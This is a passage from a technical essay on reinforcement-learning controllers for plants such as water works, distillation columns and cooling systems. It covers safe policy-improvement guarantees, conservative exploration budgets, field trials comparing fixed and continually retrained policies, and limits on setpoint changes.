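Advocates of fixed controllers could compromise by using a policy with memory, which can adapt while its parameters stay fixed because its actions depend on recent history as well as the latest measurements. Engineers could test one version and keep it, although operators would find it harder to predict than a policy without memory. It may also adapt poorly to a plant that differs greatly from its training data, in which case engineers would still need to update its parameters.

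### RL Core's water-plant controller

Martha White and Adam White, two of the leaders of the drinking-water study, later founded RL Core, which sells RLTune, a controller for water and wastewater plants. According to the company's account in WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, RLTune first learns from a year or two of a plant's records and then adapts continuously. It can change a chemical dose as often as every five minutes. According to RL Core's *Deployment & Integration*, it runs on site, and operators specify its reward and limits. RL Core's *RL Tune* promises "careful setpoint nudges" within those limits and presents the lack of a simulator as an advantage. These descriptions don't specify how often RLTune updates the policy itself.

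By June 2025, RL Core's system was adjusting chemicals and filter washing in Drayton Valley, an Alberta town of about 8,000 people (Hemmadi, 2025, *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world*). Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley’s Water Operations* lists possible gains of 13% less chemical use and 15% less water wasted in washing the filters. RL Core also claims a 47% cut in scrubber chemicals at the utility EPCOR. The company does not describe the baseline or the method behind its figures. A seasonal change in the river could by itself alter how much chemical a plant needs, and a good fixed policy might have saved as much as one that kept learning.

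## The case for learning only under a performance guarantee

Small updates can keep a policy suited to a plant as the plant changes, but even a small update can make the policy worse. Some researchers would therefore keep the current controller unless the data show, at a stated confidence such as 95%, that the updated policy performs at least as well.

Suppose the distillation column makes product worth 200 units a day. Under the incumbent it costs 100 to run, so it earns 100, and a policy that cuts that cost by 2 earns 102. The day-to-day standard deviation is still 5.

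### Four kinds of guarantee

A guarantee of policy improvement lets each new policy take over only if, with 95% confidence, its expected earnings are at least the incumbent's. The guarantee covers only average earnings, so the new policy may still have terrible days.

A cumulative guarantee applies to the whole learning period, including the experiments. It keeps total expected earnings above a chosen fraction, say 95%, of what the incumbent would have earned. It allows a very bad day once enough good days have offset it. An episode-wise guarantee sets a floor for every episode (a run with a defined start and end, such as a day or a batch), so earlier profits can't offset a bad day.

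These guarantees cover only average performance, so they don't protect the equipment. A policy could earn 102 a day and still push the column over its temperature limit once a month. Guaranteeing that constraints hold at every moment requires separate methods.

### Testing a candidate on old records

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes an algorithm that tests a new policy on records from the old one before the new policy acts. The user sets a minimum performance, usually the old policy's, and an error rate δ, such as 5%. The algorithm either returns a policy or reports that it found none. The probability that it returns a policy that performs below the minimum is at most δ.

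The algorithm uses a fifth of the records to find the most promising policy and the rest to test only that policy. It keeps the test data separate because the search compares many policies, and some look good by luck. If the algorithm tested just two policies on the same data, each with a 5% chance of being wrongly accepted, the chance of wrongly accepting at least one could reach 10%.

The test has to estimate what the candidate would have earned, using days on which the incumbent chose the actions. It multiplies each day's earnings by an importance weight,

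w = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|s_T) / π_old(a_T|s_T)],

where π(a|s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in state s. Days on which the incumbent happened to act as the candidate would have acted count for more. The average X̄ of the n weighted results is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's performance, as long as the incumbent sometimes takes every action that the candidate might take. If the weighted results have standard deviation σ, the lower bound on that performance is

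X̄ − tσ/√n,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.66 for 95% confidence and 100 days. The candidate passes if the lower bound reaches the minimum.

Suppose 100 test days on the column give an average of 102. If the weighted results vary no more than the column's usual earnings, which have a standard deviation of 5, the lower bound is 102 − 1.66 × 5/10 = 101.2, and the candidate passes. If the weights raise the standard deviation to 30, the bound falls to 97.0 and the candidate fails, although the average is still 102.

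The t-test assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed, which can be false when a few days have huge weights. Thomas and colleagues also tried a concentration inequality, which avoids this assumption but needs more data, and a bootstrap, which resamples the records to estimate the distribution. In their experiments, the bootstrap could support a claim of improvement after as few as 50 runs. On Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the concentration inequality needed 900 runs. Restricting the search to mixtures of the old policy and a new one reduced this to 400. The algorithm wrongly accepted a policy in under 0.6% of cases, compared with the 5% allowed.

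The column is a much harder case because each day's weight is the product of 288 ratios. Suppose the incumbent takes the candidate's preferred action with 99% probability at each decision. Only 5.5% of days then match the candidate throughout. Those days each get a weight of about 18 and the rest get zero, which raises the standard deviation from 5 to about 410. Proving a gain of 2 units would take more than 300 years of test days. Cutting the records into 2-hour episodes of 24 decisions would raise the matching share to 79%, but the test would then miss any effect a decision has after its episode ends.

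Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, describe the curse of horizon, in which the error in a candidate policy's estimated value can grow exponentially with the number of decisions unless the candidate stays very close to the incumbent. If the incumbent is deterministic, days on which the two policies disagree get no weight, so the candidate appears to earn less than it would. The algorithm therefore usually keeps the incumbent, which is safe but also blocks good updates.

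Frequent updating adds another problem, because every test is a new chance to accept a bad policy. Thomas and colleagues designed a version of their algorithm that keeps proposing policies as data arrive, and wrote that the chance of ever accepting a bad one was at most 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ after k updates. If δ is 5%, the bound is 60% after a year of monthly updates, and after 20 nightly updates it reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. To keep the yearly risk at 5%, each of 365 nightly tests would need an error rate of about 0.014%. Under a normal approximation, establishing the same gain at that error rate takes about five times as much data as at 5%, and each night adds only one more day of data.

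### Copying the incumbent where data are thin

SPIBB, the method in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017), counts how often the records contain each action in each state instead of weighting whole days. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the incumbent's probability of taking that action. It gives all the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value.

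Suppose that at one temperature the incumbent sets the column's steam to 49%, 50%, 51% or 52%, with probabilities of 20%, 58%, 20% and 2%. The records contain 40, 116, 40 and 4 examples of them, and the threshold is 10 examples. The new policy keeps choosing 52% steam 2% of the time, whether its four results look excellent or terrible. The best of the other three settings gets the remaining 98%. A setting of 60%, which the incumbent never uses, keeps a probability of zero however high a value the network assigns to it.

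Laroche and colleagues repeated their experiments on small simulated problems 100,000 times with fresh data. SPIBB did better than earlier methods on average and in the worst 1% of runs. They also tried a variant that may use rarely recorded actions less often than the incumbent does, but never more often. This variant was safer than the original SPIBB in the experiments, although they could not prove it safe.

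The proof for the original method allows a small loss: with probability 1 − δ, the new policy is at most ζ worse than the incumbent. It extends an earlier result that requires every action in every state to have at least

N = [8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)] × ln(2SA·2^S / δ)

examples, where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and V is the largest possible total reward. Suppose engineers divide the column's temperature into 10 bands and its steam into 5 settings, and choose γ = 0.9, δ = 5% and a ζ of one tenth of V. N is then about 1.2 million. At 288 decisions a day, spread evenly, collecting the data would take more than 500 years. The experiments in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) used a threshold of 10. At thresholds a plant could actually reach, the case for SPIBB therefore depends on simulations and not on the proof. The permitted loss can also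 accumulate: if each accepted policy becomes the incumbent for the next comparison, k updates could lose up to kζ.

Jiang and Xie describe another way to compare a new policy with the incumbent. Their algorithm chooses the policy whose smallest advantage over the incumbent, across all plant models that fit the records, is largest. The incumbent's advantage over itself is zero in every model, so the chosen policy's smallest advantage is at least zero. If one of the models is correct, the chosen policy is therefore no worse than the incumbent on the real plant.

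SPIBB needs the incumbent's action probabilities, which nobody has written down if the incumbent is a team of operators. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds for the case where an algorithm estimates these probabilities from the records. A deterministic incumbent is a more serious obstacle. Every alternative action then has a count of zero in the records, so SPIBB returns the same policy and the plant never improves. Improvement requires trying other actions, and a cumulative guarantee can limit the total performance lost during those trials.

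### A budget for experiments

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, worked out such a limit for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and observes only the chosen option's reward. On the column, the options could be the incumbent and a few candidate policies, each of which runs for a day at a time. If the incumbent earns μ₀ a day on average, and the policy in use on day s earns μ_s on average, the rule for every day t is

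μ₁ + … + μ_t ≥ (1 − α)tμ₀,

where α is the fraction of earnings that the plant is willing to risk. Subtracting the right side from the left gives the budget:

Z_t = μ₁ + … + μ_t − (1 − α)tμ₀.

The rule holds as long as the budget is not negative. A day on a policy that earns μ changes the budget by μ − (1 − α)μ₀, so a day on the incumbent, which earns μ₀, adds αμ₀.

With α = 0.05 and an incumbent that earns 100 a day, each day on the incumbent adds 5 to the budget, so 20 days build a budget of 100. A policy that earns 90 a day uses 5 a day, so it can run for 20 days. Total earnings over the 40 days are then 3,800, exactly 95% of the 4,000 that the incumbent would have earned. A policy that earns nothing uses 95 a day, so it can run for only one day. A policy that earns 97 a day adds 2 a day to the budget even though it is worse than the incumbent. One that earns 102 adds 7, so a successful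 experiment leaves more budget for later ones.

The formula works only when earnings are positive. If the reward were the column's operating cost of 100 a day, counted as −100, the minimum would be −95, which the incumbent itself does not achieve. Engineers would instead cap the total cost at 105% of the incumbent's.

A candidate policy's true earnings are uncertain, so the algorithm from Wu and colleagues uses upper and lower estimates based on the data. It proposes the policy with the highest upper estimate, because that policy could be the best. It then uses lower estimates to calculate what the budget would be after running that policy. If the result is at least zero, the algorithm runs the policy; otherwise, it runs the incumbent for another day.

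A simpler method is to run the incumbent until the budget covers the largest possible loss from all later learning. Wu and colleagues found that this multiplies the worst-case loss from learning by a factor that grows as α shrinks. Their own algorithm adds only a loss roughly proportional to 1/α, and they proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

The lower estimates largely determine how fast a plant can experiment. If a candidate might earn nothing, each trial day requires 19 days on the incumbent. If offline tests show that it will earn at least 90, each trial day requires only one.

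### Why learning cannot promise to be never worse

If a plant manager set α = 0 so that learning never reduced performance, a day on the incumbent would add nothing to the budget, and the learner could never try a policy that might turn out worse. It could adopt only policies that other data had already shown to be good.

No guarantee can cover actual earnings at every moment, because even the best possible policy can fall behind through bad luck, as Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. On the column, a policy that saves 2 units a day will often earn less than the incumbent on its first day. An allowance for luck would have to grow with the square root of time. After 100 independent days, the difference between two policies' totals has a standard deviation of about 71 units from chance alone. Guarantees during learning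 therefore usually concern expected earnings and hold with high probability.

### When returning to the incumbent does not restore performance

In a bandit problem, returning to the incumbent policy after a failed trial restores the usual reward immediately, but a plant may take longer to recover. A bad policy can leave the wrong mixture throughout a distillation column, or fill a tank with impure product that has to go through the column again.

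Suppose a one-day trial earns nothing, and the incumbent earns only 60 the next day while it restores normal operation. That recovery day takes 35 from the budget instead of adding 5. If the plant saved for 20 days before the trial, the trial leaves a budget of 5 and the recovery day lowers it to −30. The plant needed to save for 26 days to cover both.

Garcelon and colleagues account for this by separating a policy's long-run average reward, g, from the effect of its starting state. Over t steps, the policy's expected total reward is at least tg − h, where h is the largest difference the starting state can make. Their algorithm, CUCRL2, keeps a range of plant models that fit the data. It picks the policy that would do best in the most favourable model, then uses the least favourable model to check whether running that policy would still meet the performance guarantee. The check subtracts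 an allowance for h every time a policy starts.

This allowance favours infrequent policy changes. Suppose it is 10 units and the check treats each day as a new start. Each day on the incumbent then adds 5 units to the budget and the allowance subtracts 10, so the budget never grows large enough for an experiment. If each policy runs for 30 days, the incumbent adds 150 units and the allowance still subtracts only 10.

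Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on a simulated stockroom with space for six items, where the incumbent's long-run average reward was about 94% of the best possible. CUCRL2 never broke its cumulative limit, while the same algorithm without the check often broke it early on. With a smaller α, CUCRL2 ran the incumbent for longer at the start.

The proof assumes that the plant eventually returns to every state under any policy. This is plausible for a column that can recover from producing a batch of impure product, but false for one with a ruptured vessel. A budget can limit temporary losses, but preventing irreversible damage requires other methods.

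### Guarantees for every episode and without a plant model

*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) requires the expected reward of every episode to stay above a floor. High reward in earlier episodes can't offset a shortfall in a later one, so the paper's StepMix algorithm limits risk by mixing two policies. At each decision, it follows the optimistic policy with some probability and the incumbent policy otherwise. It adjusts that probability so that even a pessimistic estimate of the episode's reward stays above the floor.

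This is still a guarantee about an average. Suppose operators choose each day's policy at random, with a 12.5% chance of using the new one. The incumbent earns 100 a day, and the new policy might earn as little as 60. Expected earnings are then at least 95 every day, but the plant may earn only 60 on a day when it runs the new policy.

Li and colleagues proved that enforcing a performance floor in every episode adds little to the total performance lost during learning over a long period. In their bound, however, halving the permitted loss per episode quadruples the added loss. The proof also requires a finite number of states and the same starting state for every episode.

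*Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) extends the cumulative guarantee to continuous states and actions without a model of the plant. Its algorithm, COPTIMIST, uses importance weights and combines the records of all earlier policies. It caps the largest weights, which makes the estimates less variable but introduces some bias. As in the bandit algorithm, it uses an upper estimate to select the next policy and lower estimates to determine whether the budget allows it.

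The proof for COPTIMIST assumes that policies overlap enough for past records to remain informative about any policy the algorithm might select. It also assumes that operation is divided into fixed-length episodes, each starting afresh. Daoudi and colleagues also built a version for neural networks, but the evidence for it is experimental.

### Applying the guarantees to a continuous plant

The experiments on these methods used simulations, except for a marketing study by Thomas and colleagues that used a company's data. A plant that runs around the clock differs in several ways from the assumptions behind these methods.

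Many of the proofs assume that the incumbent's expected performance is known. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) treats this as reasonable because a company can estimate that performance well, and Garcelon and colleagues agree because the company has historical data. On a plant, those data go out of date. After 100 days of fouling, for example, the column's incumbent earns 98. A new policy that earns 99 is an improvement, but it looks like a loss against the old figure of 100. If engineers lower the benchmark to 98 and someone then cleans the equipment, a policy that earns 99 will pass even though the incumbent would again earn 100. Wu and colleagues showed that an algorithm can estimate the incumbent's performance during learning with little further loss of performance. On a changing plant, it would have to rerun the incumbent repeatedly to keep that estimate current.

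The proofs also assume that the plant doesn't change, and Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate when it does. For a waterworks on a river, a 95% confidence level calculated from winter records may be unreliable during the spring thaw, when the policy is most likely to need an update.

Simulated episodes can all start from the same state, but the column cannot be reset this way. Even if engineers treated each day as an episode and discarded the first two hours while the column settled, fouled heat exchangers and full storage tanks would carry over to the next day. An algae pond comes closer to having episodes because its controller stops every night, but any harm to the algae would last overnight.

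The number of states is another obstacle. Six measurements with 10 bands each give a million possible states, but the column's controller makes only about 105,000 decisions a year. Neural networks can generalise between similar states, and Laroche and colleagues built a version of SPIBB that estimates counts instead of tallying them. However, Jiang and Xie note that the common method of estimating a neural network's uncertainty from its last-layer features breaks the theoretical guarantee.

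The bandit budget may be the easiest of these methods to use on a plant, because it compares a few policies by their total earnings and needs no list of states. If each policy runs for much longer than the settling time, most short-lived effects of the previous policy have little influence on its total. With α = 0.05, a 30-day trial of a policy that might earn only 90 a day requires 30 days on the incumbent. Operators could therefore try about six such policies a year on the column, or more if some did well. A 30-day trial would limit the loss from a bad policy but would often be too short to confirm a gain of 2 units a day.

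## What trials on running plants have shown

A learned controller can outperform the plant's existing controller because of its offline training, its continued learning on the plant, or both. Most plant trials compare it only with the existing controller, so their results combine the two effects. To measure the effect of continued learning, engineers would also have to run a fixed copy of the same policy on the same plant.

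Plant trials of any kind are scarce. Durkin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that reinforcement learning was rarely used in real industrial processes, particularly high-stakes ones such as chemical production. The cooling plants and the algae pond provide most of the evidence on continued learning, because their policies were retrained every day during the trials.

### Two cooling plants

Luo and colleagues ran a controller called BCOOLER on the cooling plants. DeepMind and Google developed it and tested it for three months at each site with Trane, which supplied the building management systems.

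BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days, so each ran on each day of the week once a fortnight and both faced similar weather. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load and compared the controllers within each group. They then averaged the differences, giving more weight to the conditions in which the plant spent more time.

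BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the rules at one site and 13% less at the other. In the trial for which Luo and colleagues published constraint results, it stayed within its limits about as often as the rules did. The rules were a fairly strong baseline because engineers had tuned them before the trial. Some of the savings came from running the cooling towers harder. The towers used more power but sent colder water to the chillers, which reduced the chillers' power use by more than the towers' increased.

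The savings grew during the trial. Luo and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: daily retraining may have improved the policy, they fixed software faults along the way, and autumn weather may have left more room for savings. Their results support the weather explanation, since BCOOLER saved more when the air was cool and the load was low.

Comparing the controllers within weather groups does not remove this effect. Suppose a fixed policy always saves 5% in warm hours and 15% in cool ones. If 80% of the hours are warm in the first month and only 20% in the third, its savings rise from 7% to 13% even though the policy has not changed.

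Luo and colleagues ran no ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system to measure its contribution. The trial was too short to run each version of the system for long enough under varied conditions. The 9% and 13% therefore describe the whole system, including the hand-written rules that chose how many chillers to run and the engineers who corrected faults and relaxed constraints that had proved too tight.

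The condenser-water pumps provide a better argument for learning from live operation. These pumps use a lot of power, but the value network could not learn how the number of pumps affected total energy use, because the rule-based controller's records varied too little. The researchers therefore trained only on data that BCOOLER had generated, although they had about ten times as much from the rule-based controller. They also describe daily retraining on all data to date, so the training set may have changed during the project. They did not measure how much energy they saved by training only on BCOOLER's data. The pump example also doesn't show whether updates need to continue, because engineers could collect varied data for a month, train a policy on it and then keep that policy fixed.

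BCOOLER also learned to compensate for a miscalibrated sensor. A chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F, which produced water at 45°F. If technicians had then recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setpoint would have produced water at 47°F, above the limit. A fixed policy might have kept using that setpoint indefinitely, while a policy retrained daily could have corrected it, but only after collecting enough new records to outweigh the old ones.

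### The algae pond

Gil and colleagues compared a fixed policy with a fine-tuned copy, but only in simulation. They trained the policy on two simulated days of PID control with weather data from April, then tested three controllers over three simulated days with weather from November 2023.

| Controller | Error | Control effort |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 2339.1 | 302.43 |
| Fixed policy | 2276.9 | 149.53 |
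| Fine-tuned policy | 2162.0 | 140.30 |

Error is the absolute difference between the pH and its setpoint, summed over time. Control effort is the sum of the changes in carbon dioxide flow. Lower values are better for both.

The fine-tuned policy had 8% less error than the PID controller and 5% less than the fixed policy. Offline training accounted for 62 of the total error reduction of 177, and fine-tuning for the other 115. But offline training reduced control effort far more than fine-tuning did. The fixed policy used half as much effort as the PID controller, and fine-tuning cut that by only another 6%.

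This is direct evidence that fine-tuning can help, but the test favoured fine-tuning because the fixed policy was trained on two April days and then run in November. A policy trained on records from every season might have needed less correction. The two copies were identical until the first night, so the whole difference came from two nightly updates. Three days are too few to show whether later updates would keep improving the policy or eventually make it worse.

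The journal version, *Reinforcement learning meets bioprocess control through behavior cloning* (2025), adds a simulated comparison with model predictive control, which uses a model of the process to plan several moves ahead. The fine-tuned policy had 6% less error than model predictive control. This implies the fixed policy was only about 1% better, so fine-tuning accounted for most of the advantage over this stronger incumbent.

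Gil and colleagues ran the policy on the real pond from 21 to 28 June 2025. They trained it for another 350 epochs over those seven nights, less than a tenth of the 4,000 in the offline stage.

On the four days of PID control that supplied the training data, the pH strayed from its setpoint by up to 0.27. Under the learning policy, the largest deviation caused by an ordinary disturbance was 0.11, on the fifth day, during a long inflow of fresh liquid. Over the last three days it was 0.08. The policy overshot the setpoint much less on the second morning than on the first. Both were weekend days with similar conditions, and Gil and colleagues attribute the improvement to the first night's training.

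That explanation is plausible, but it is based on one pair of days. The smaller deviations at the end of the week may also reflect smaller disturbances. Technicians recalibrated the pH sensors on the third day, and communication failures on the sixth and seventh days stopped some of the policy's actions from reaching the pond. The peak deviations exclude both events. If the replay buffer stored those actions, the policy also learned from false examples during nightly training.

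The real trial did not test a fixed policy. The site has a second pond with identical characteristics, so a future trial could run a fixed copy of the controller on one pond while another copy keeps learning on the other. Both copies would face the same weather, and the comparison would be fair if the two cultures were in similar condition.

### The refinery and a second distillation column

A crude distillation unit separates crude oil into fractions such as naphtha and diesel. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of reinforcement learning for enhanced pressure control*, describe a learned pressure controller for a 190,000-barrel unit. Operators had controlled the pressure manually, and logs of their actions supplied the training data. A standard algorithm estimated values badly when it learned only from these logs. The researchers therefore made its value estimates more conservative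 and gave it information about the total reward that followed each recorded moment.

Operators spent 84% less time intervening, and the cumulative error in pressure control fell by 12.8%. The drop in intervention time mainly measures saved labour, and any automatic controller that operators trusted would have saved much of it. The drop in error is a better measure of control quality, but it is relative to manual operation, not a well-tuned automatic controller.

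It is unclear how much of the error reduction came from learning after deployment. The paper's abstract describes a policy trained offline on operator logs, but the keywords include "Offline to online reinforcement learning". Gil and colleagues write that Seo's team improved the policy through online retraining. Neither the abstract nor that description includes the retraining frequency or makes clear whether the 12.8% includes any gain from retraining. The figure is therefore good evidence for learned control, but not for learning after deployment.

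Bloor and colleagues describe another controller that was trained offline and then fine-tuned online. It controlled temperature in an industrial dividing-wall column, which uses an internal wall to separate several products in one vessel. The policy was a network with memory, trained with Cal-QL, an offline method that prepares a policy for later fine-tuning. Operators had run the column manually, so the records contained discrete moves instead of smooth adjustments. Bloor and colleagues call the pre-training successful but do not report the gain from fine-tuning separately.

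### Gains without continued learning

Policies trained only offline have produced gains of a similar size. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested one in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. Each room had 10 or 11 cooling units, and the policy set each unit's fan speed and water valve. It learned from historical records without a simulator. The operator first let it control four units in a room, then six, then all of them.

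The policy ran for more than 2,000 hours in 2024 without breaking a temperature limit. Zhan and colleagues found that it used 14% to 21% less cooling energy per unit of server energy than the existing PID controllers.

The comparison was less careful than BCOOLER's. In the main test, the PID controllers ran for several hours on 5 and 6 May, and the policy ran for similar periods over the next three days and saved 14% to 18%. The largest savings, 20% and 21%, came from runs in late October and November, but the researchers compared them with PID control in May. The policy was controlling every unit by then, which probably helped, but the temperature of the incoming water may also have changed.

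In a longer test, the policy controlled four units for 14 days from 17 June, and the PID controllers took over for the next 14. The policy used less cooling energy at every level of server load. Because the two periods were consecutive, a change in conditions at the start of July would have affected only the PID result. Alternating the controllers daily would have spread such changes across both.

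Zhan and colleagues also built a test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit, where they could compare offline methods more freely. Conservative Q-learning used relatively little energy but often let the air get too warm, so caution about unrecorded actions does not by itself keep a plant within its limits.

The researchers' own method used a model of the room's layout and constrained it so that reversing time should reverse the predicted changes, a symmetry taken from physics. In the test room, the policy saved more energy with this constraint than without it. Better offline training can therefore increase savings on real equipment without changing the policy once it is running.

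In a second example, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Partially Observed Industrial System Based on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, controlled a copper mine's paste thickener, a tank in which solids settle out of slurry and leave at the bottom as a dense mixture. They designed a PID controller to collect training data instead of relying on the mine's existing records. The resulting policy learned only offline and reduced the error in the mixture's concentration by more than 12% on the real thickener.

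The evidence from the ENEOS butadiene column is similar. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) says the column's algorithm can run without retraining for every operational change.

Double-digit savings are evidently possible without continued learning, so similar savings from a policy that retrains daily are weak evidence for the retraining. But none of these results shows that a fixed policy is as good as one that keeps learning. BCOOLER was compared with tuned rules for a whole chiller plant, while the data-centre policy replaced separate PID controllers for individual air units. Either policy might have saved more or less on the other's plant.

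### Research in 2026

Studies published in 2026 have examined fine-tuning in simulation, on recorded plant data and on robots. Zhuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on a simulated chemical reactor, then reduced the reactor's volume by 2.5% to imitate a mismatch between model and plant. Fine-tuning the trained policy in the altered reactor worked better than training a new one from scratch. This shows that starting from a trained policy helps, but on a plant the relevant alternative to fine-tuning is usually to leave the trained policy unchanged.

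The local news site Big West Country reports that Drayton Valley adopted an AI system for its water plant in 2024 and that people still manage and operate the process. The report does not compare the system with a fixed version, so it cannot show whether online fine-tuning helps.

Recent research at Drayton Valley addresses the more basic problem of choosing the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves a network's parameters. Too low a rate leaves the network out of date, and too high a rate can make it unstable. Trying several rates on the live plant would be slow and risky, so Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, tested them on artificial sensor histories instead. Their method finds recorded moments that resemble the current one, uses what happened after one of them as the next step, and repeats. This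 produces a long new sequence in which every step comes from real records.

The researchers let networks learn from these sequences at different rates, then checked whether the rates ranked in the same order on real data from a later period. They generally did. Neural-network models of the plant did much worse, and their artificial histories usually broke down after 50 to 100 steps. Coblin and colleagues also extended the method to a year of records and to networks already trained offline.

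However, their networks only predicted sensor readings. For a controller, the artificial history would also have to show how the plant responds to each action. Records from a deterministic controller contain few examples of these responses, so the method would probably be least reliable for the actions that engineers most want to test.

Robotics has much more direct evidence. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) describes more than 100 training runs in which policies trained in simulation kept learning on a real robot arm, four-legged robot or small race car. The full method improved performance steadily, but learning could become unstable without parts of it, such as keeping old data in the replay buffer or updating the policy more slowly than the value network. The algae-pond trial also started with old data in its buffer and used a policy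 learning rate one tenth of the value network's.

These runs show that fine-tuning can work on physical equipment and that its success depends on details of the training. Researchers can repeat a robot trial many times from nearly the same starting point, whereas a plant operator may have only one distillation column, where the weather never repeats exactly and a poor update means lost product.

### Alternating fixed and fine-tuned copies

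A plant trial could isolate the effect of continued learning by alternating two copies of one policy. On the hypothetical distillation column, engineers would train the policy offline, then freeze one copy and retrain the other every night. In each two-day period, each copy would run the column for one day, in random order. Engineers would discard data from the first two hours after each handover, while the column settled.

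Both copies would have the same constraints and, apart from the retraining, the same software. Engineers would fix any fault in both, and changes in the weather would affect both about equally, which would remove the alternative explanations for BCOOLER's growing savings. Operators should preferably not know which copy is running, because they may intervene more often with the one they trust less.

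The trial would have to be long. Suppose fouling adds 0.02 units a day to the fixed copy's daily cost, and nightly retraining removes this loss completely. The benefit starts near zero and grows, so a short trial measures it when it is smallest. With a day-to-day standard deviation of 5 units and independent days, the expected results are:

| Length of trial | Average benefit per day | Standard error |
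|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 0.08 units | 3.5 units |
| 90 days | 0.9 units | 1.1 units |
| 180 days | 1.8 units | 0.75 units |
| 365 days | 3.65 units | 0.52 units |

A trial as short as the one on the algae pond would give almost no information about this benefit. Even after three months, the length of each BCOOLER trial, the expected benefit is smaller than the standard error. After six months it is 2.4 times the standard error, which would usually be enough to detect it. Comparing days with similar weather and feed would reduce the noise and somewhat shorten the trial needed.

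A full year would be better still, because the benefit may differ between seasons. A year is also more likely to include events such as a heat-exchanger cleaning or a sensor recalibration, after which a policy's earlier training may suddenly lead to poor control. Engineers should count constraint violations separately, because a copy could save energy on average but still cause more dangerous temperature peaks.

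If fine-tuning works as well as assumed, running the fixed copy on half the days of the year would cost about 670 units, as much as a week of operation. The comparison would show whether continued learning is worthwhile. If nightly updates made the policy worse, running the fixed copy on those days would reduce the plant's losses.

Alternating the copies daily would miss slow damage. If one copy fouled the heat exchangers faster, the other would start the next day with the same dirty exchangers, and the fouling would count equally against both. Running two identical units side by side, like the ponds in Almería, could reveal it. Engineers would have to swap the copies between units at long intervals to rule out differences between the units as the cause.

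A plant could also retrain less often, such as monthly. On the column, retraining nightly instead of monthly would save only about 0.3 units a day, and detecting that difference at two standard errors would take about 13 years of alternating days. A trial on a plant that changes this slowly could show whether retraining helps, but not whether it needs to be nightly. A waterworks during a spring thaw would be a better place to test the need for nightly retraining.

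## Limits on the size and speed of setpoint changes

When a trial runs for months, a bad update has more time to damage the plant. Engineers can reduce that risk with a limiter, which is software between the policy and the plant that restricts how far and how fast setpoints move. Training does not change the limiter, so it works the same way after every update.

### Hard limits

In the formulas below, aₜ is the setpoint that the policy outputs at decision t, and uₜ is the one that the plant receives. The function clip(x, l, h) = min(max(x, l), h) returns x if it lies between l and h, and otherwise returns the nearer bound.

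| Limit | Setpoint sent to the plant | Example for the column's steam |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute bounds | clip(aₜ, u_min, u_max) | 35% to 65% |
| Cap per move | clip(aₜ, uₜ₋₁ − δ, uₜ₋₁ + δ) | δ = 0.5% |
| Cap per period | clip(aₜ, H − D, L + D) | D = 3.75% in 2 hours |
| Minimum wait | aₜ if the wait is over, otherwise uₜ₋₁ | 20 minutes |

H and L are the highest and lowest setpoints of the past 2 hours. The limiter finds the range that satisfies all the bounds and caps, then clips the proposal to that range. If the current setpoint is within the absolute bounds, it is also within this range, so the policy can leave it unchanged.

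In the BCOOLER cooling plants, a chiller could turn on and off at most once every 2 hours. Before turning one off, the controller therefore had to predict whether the others could meet demand for the next 2 hours. A longer minimum wait between switches requires a longer forecast.

Clipping several setpoints separately can change the direction of a combined move as well as its size. *FreeSpeed* (2026) describes this problem in a simulated robot arm, where 59.7% of actions exceeded the usual bound when the arm ran at double speed. On the column, 1% more steam raises the temperature by 0.8 °C. Suppose one point more reflux lowers it by 0.3 °C, and the policy proposes 1.5% more steam and 4 points more reflux, so that the two effects cancel. If the limiter clips both moves to 0.5, the temperature rises by 0.25 °C. Multiplying both moves by the same factor, here one eighth, would leave the temperature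 unchanged.

### How far the setpoint can move before the plant responds

A cap of 0.5% per decision still allows the policy to push the column's temperature past its 3 °C margin. One such move changes the temperature by only 0.4 °C, but the policy decides every 5 minutes and the dead time is 10 minutes, so it can raise the steam setpoint by 1% before any response is visible. Within one settling time of 2 hours, it can make 24 moves, a total of 12%, which would eventually raise the temperature by 12 × 0.8 = 9.6 °C.

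The column therefore also needs a cap of 3/0.8 = 3.75% per 2 hours. The period should be at least as long as the settling time, so that a move's full effect is visible before the limiter allows further moves in its place.

Even this cap leaves no margin for a change in the feed or an error in the estimated response. If engineers reserve 1 °C for disturbances and assume that 1% more steam could add as much as 1 °C, the cap falls to 2%. The cap also doesn't stop a policy that keeps raising the steam, since it allows another increase in the next 2 hours. It only gives time for an alarm, an operator or a constraint check to respond to the rising temperature.

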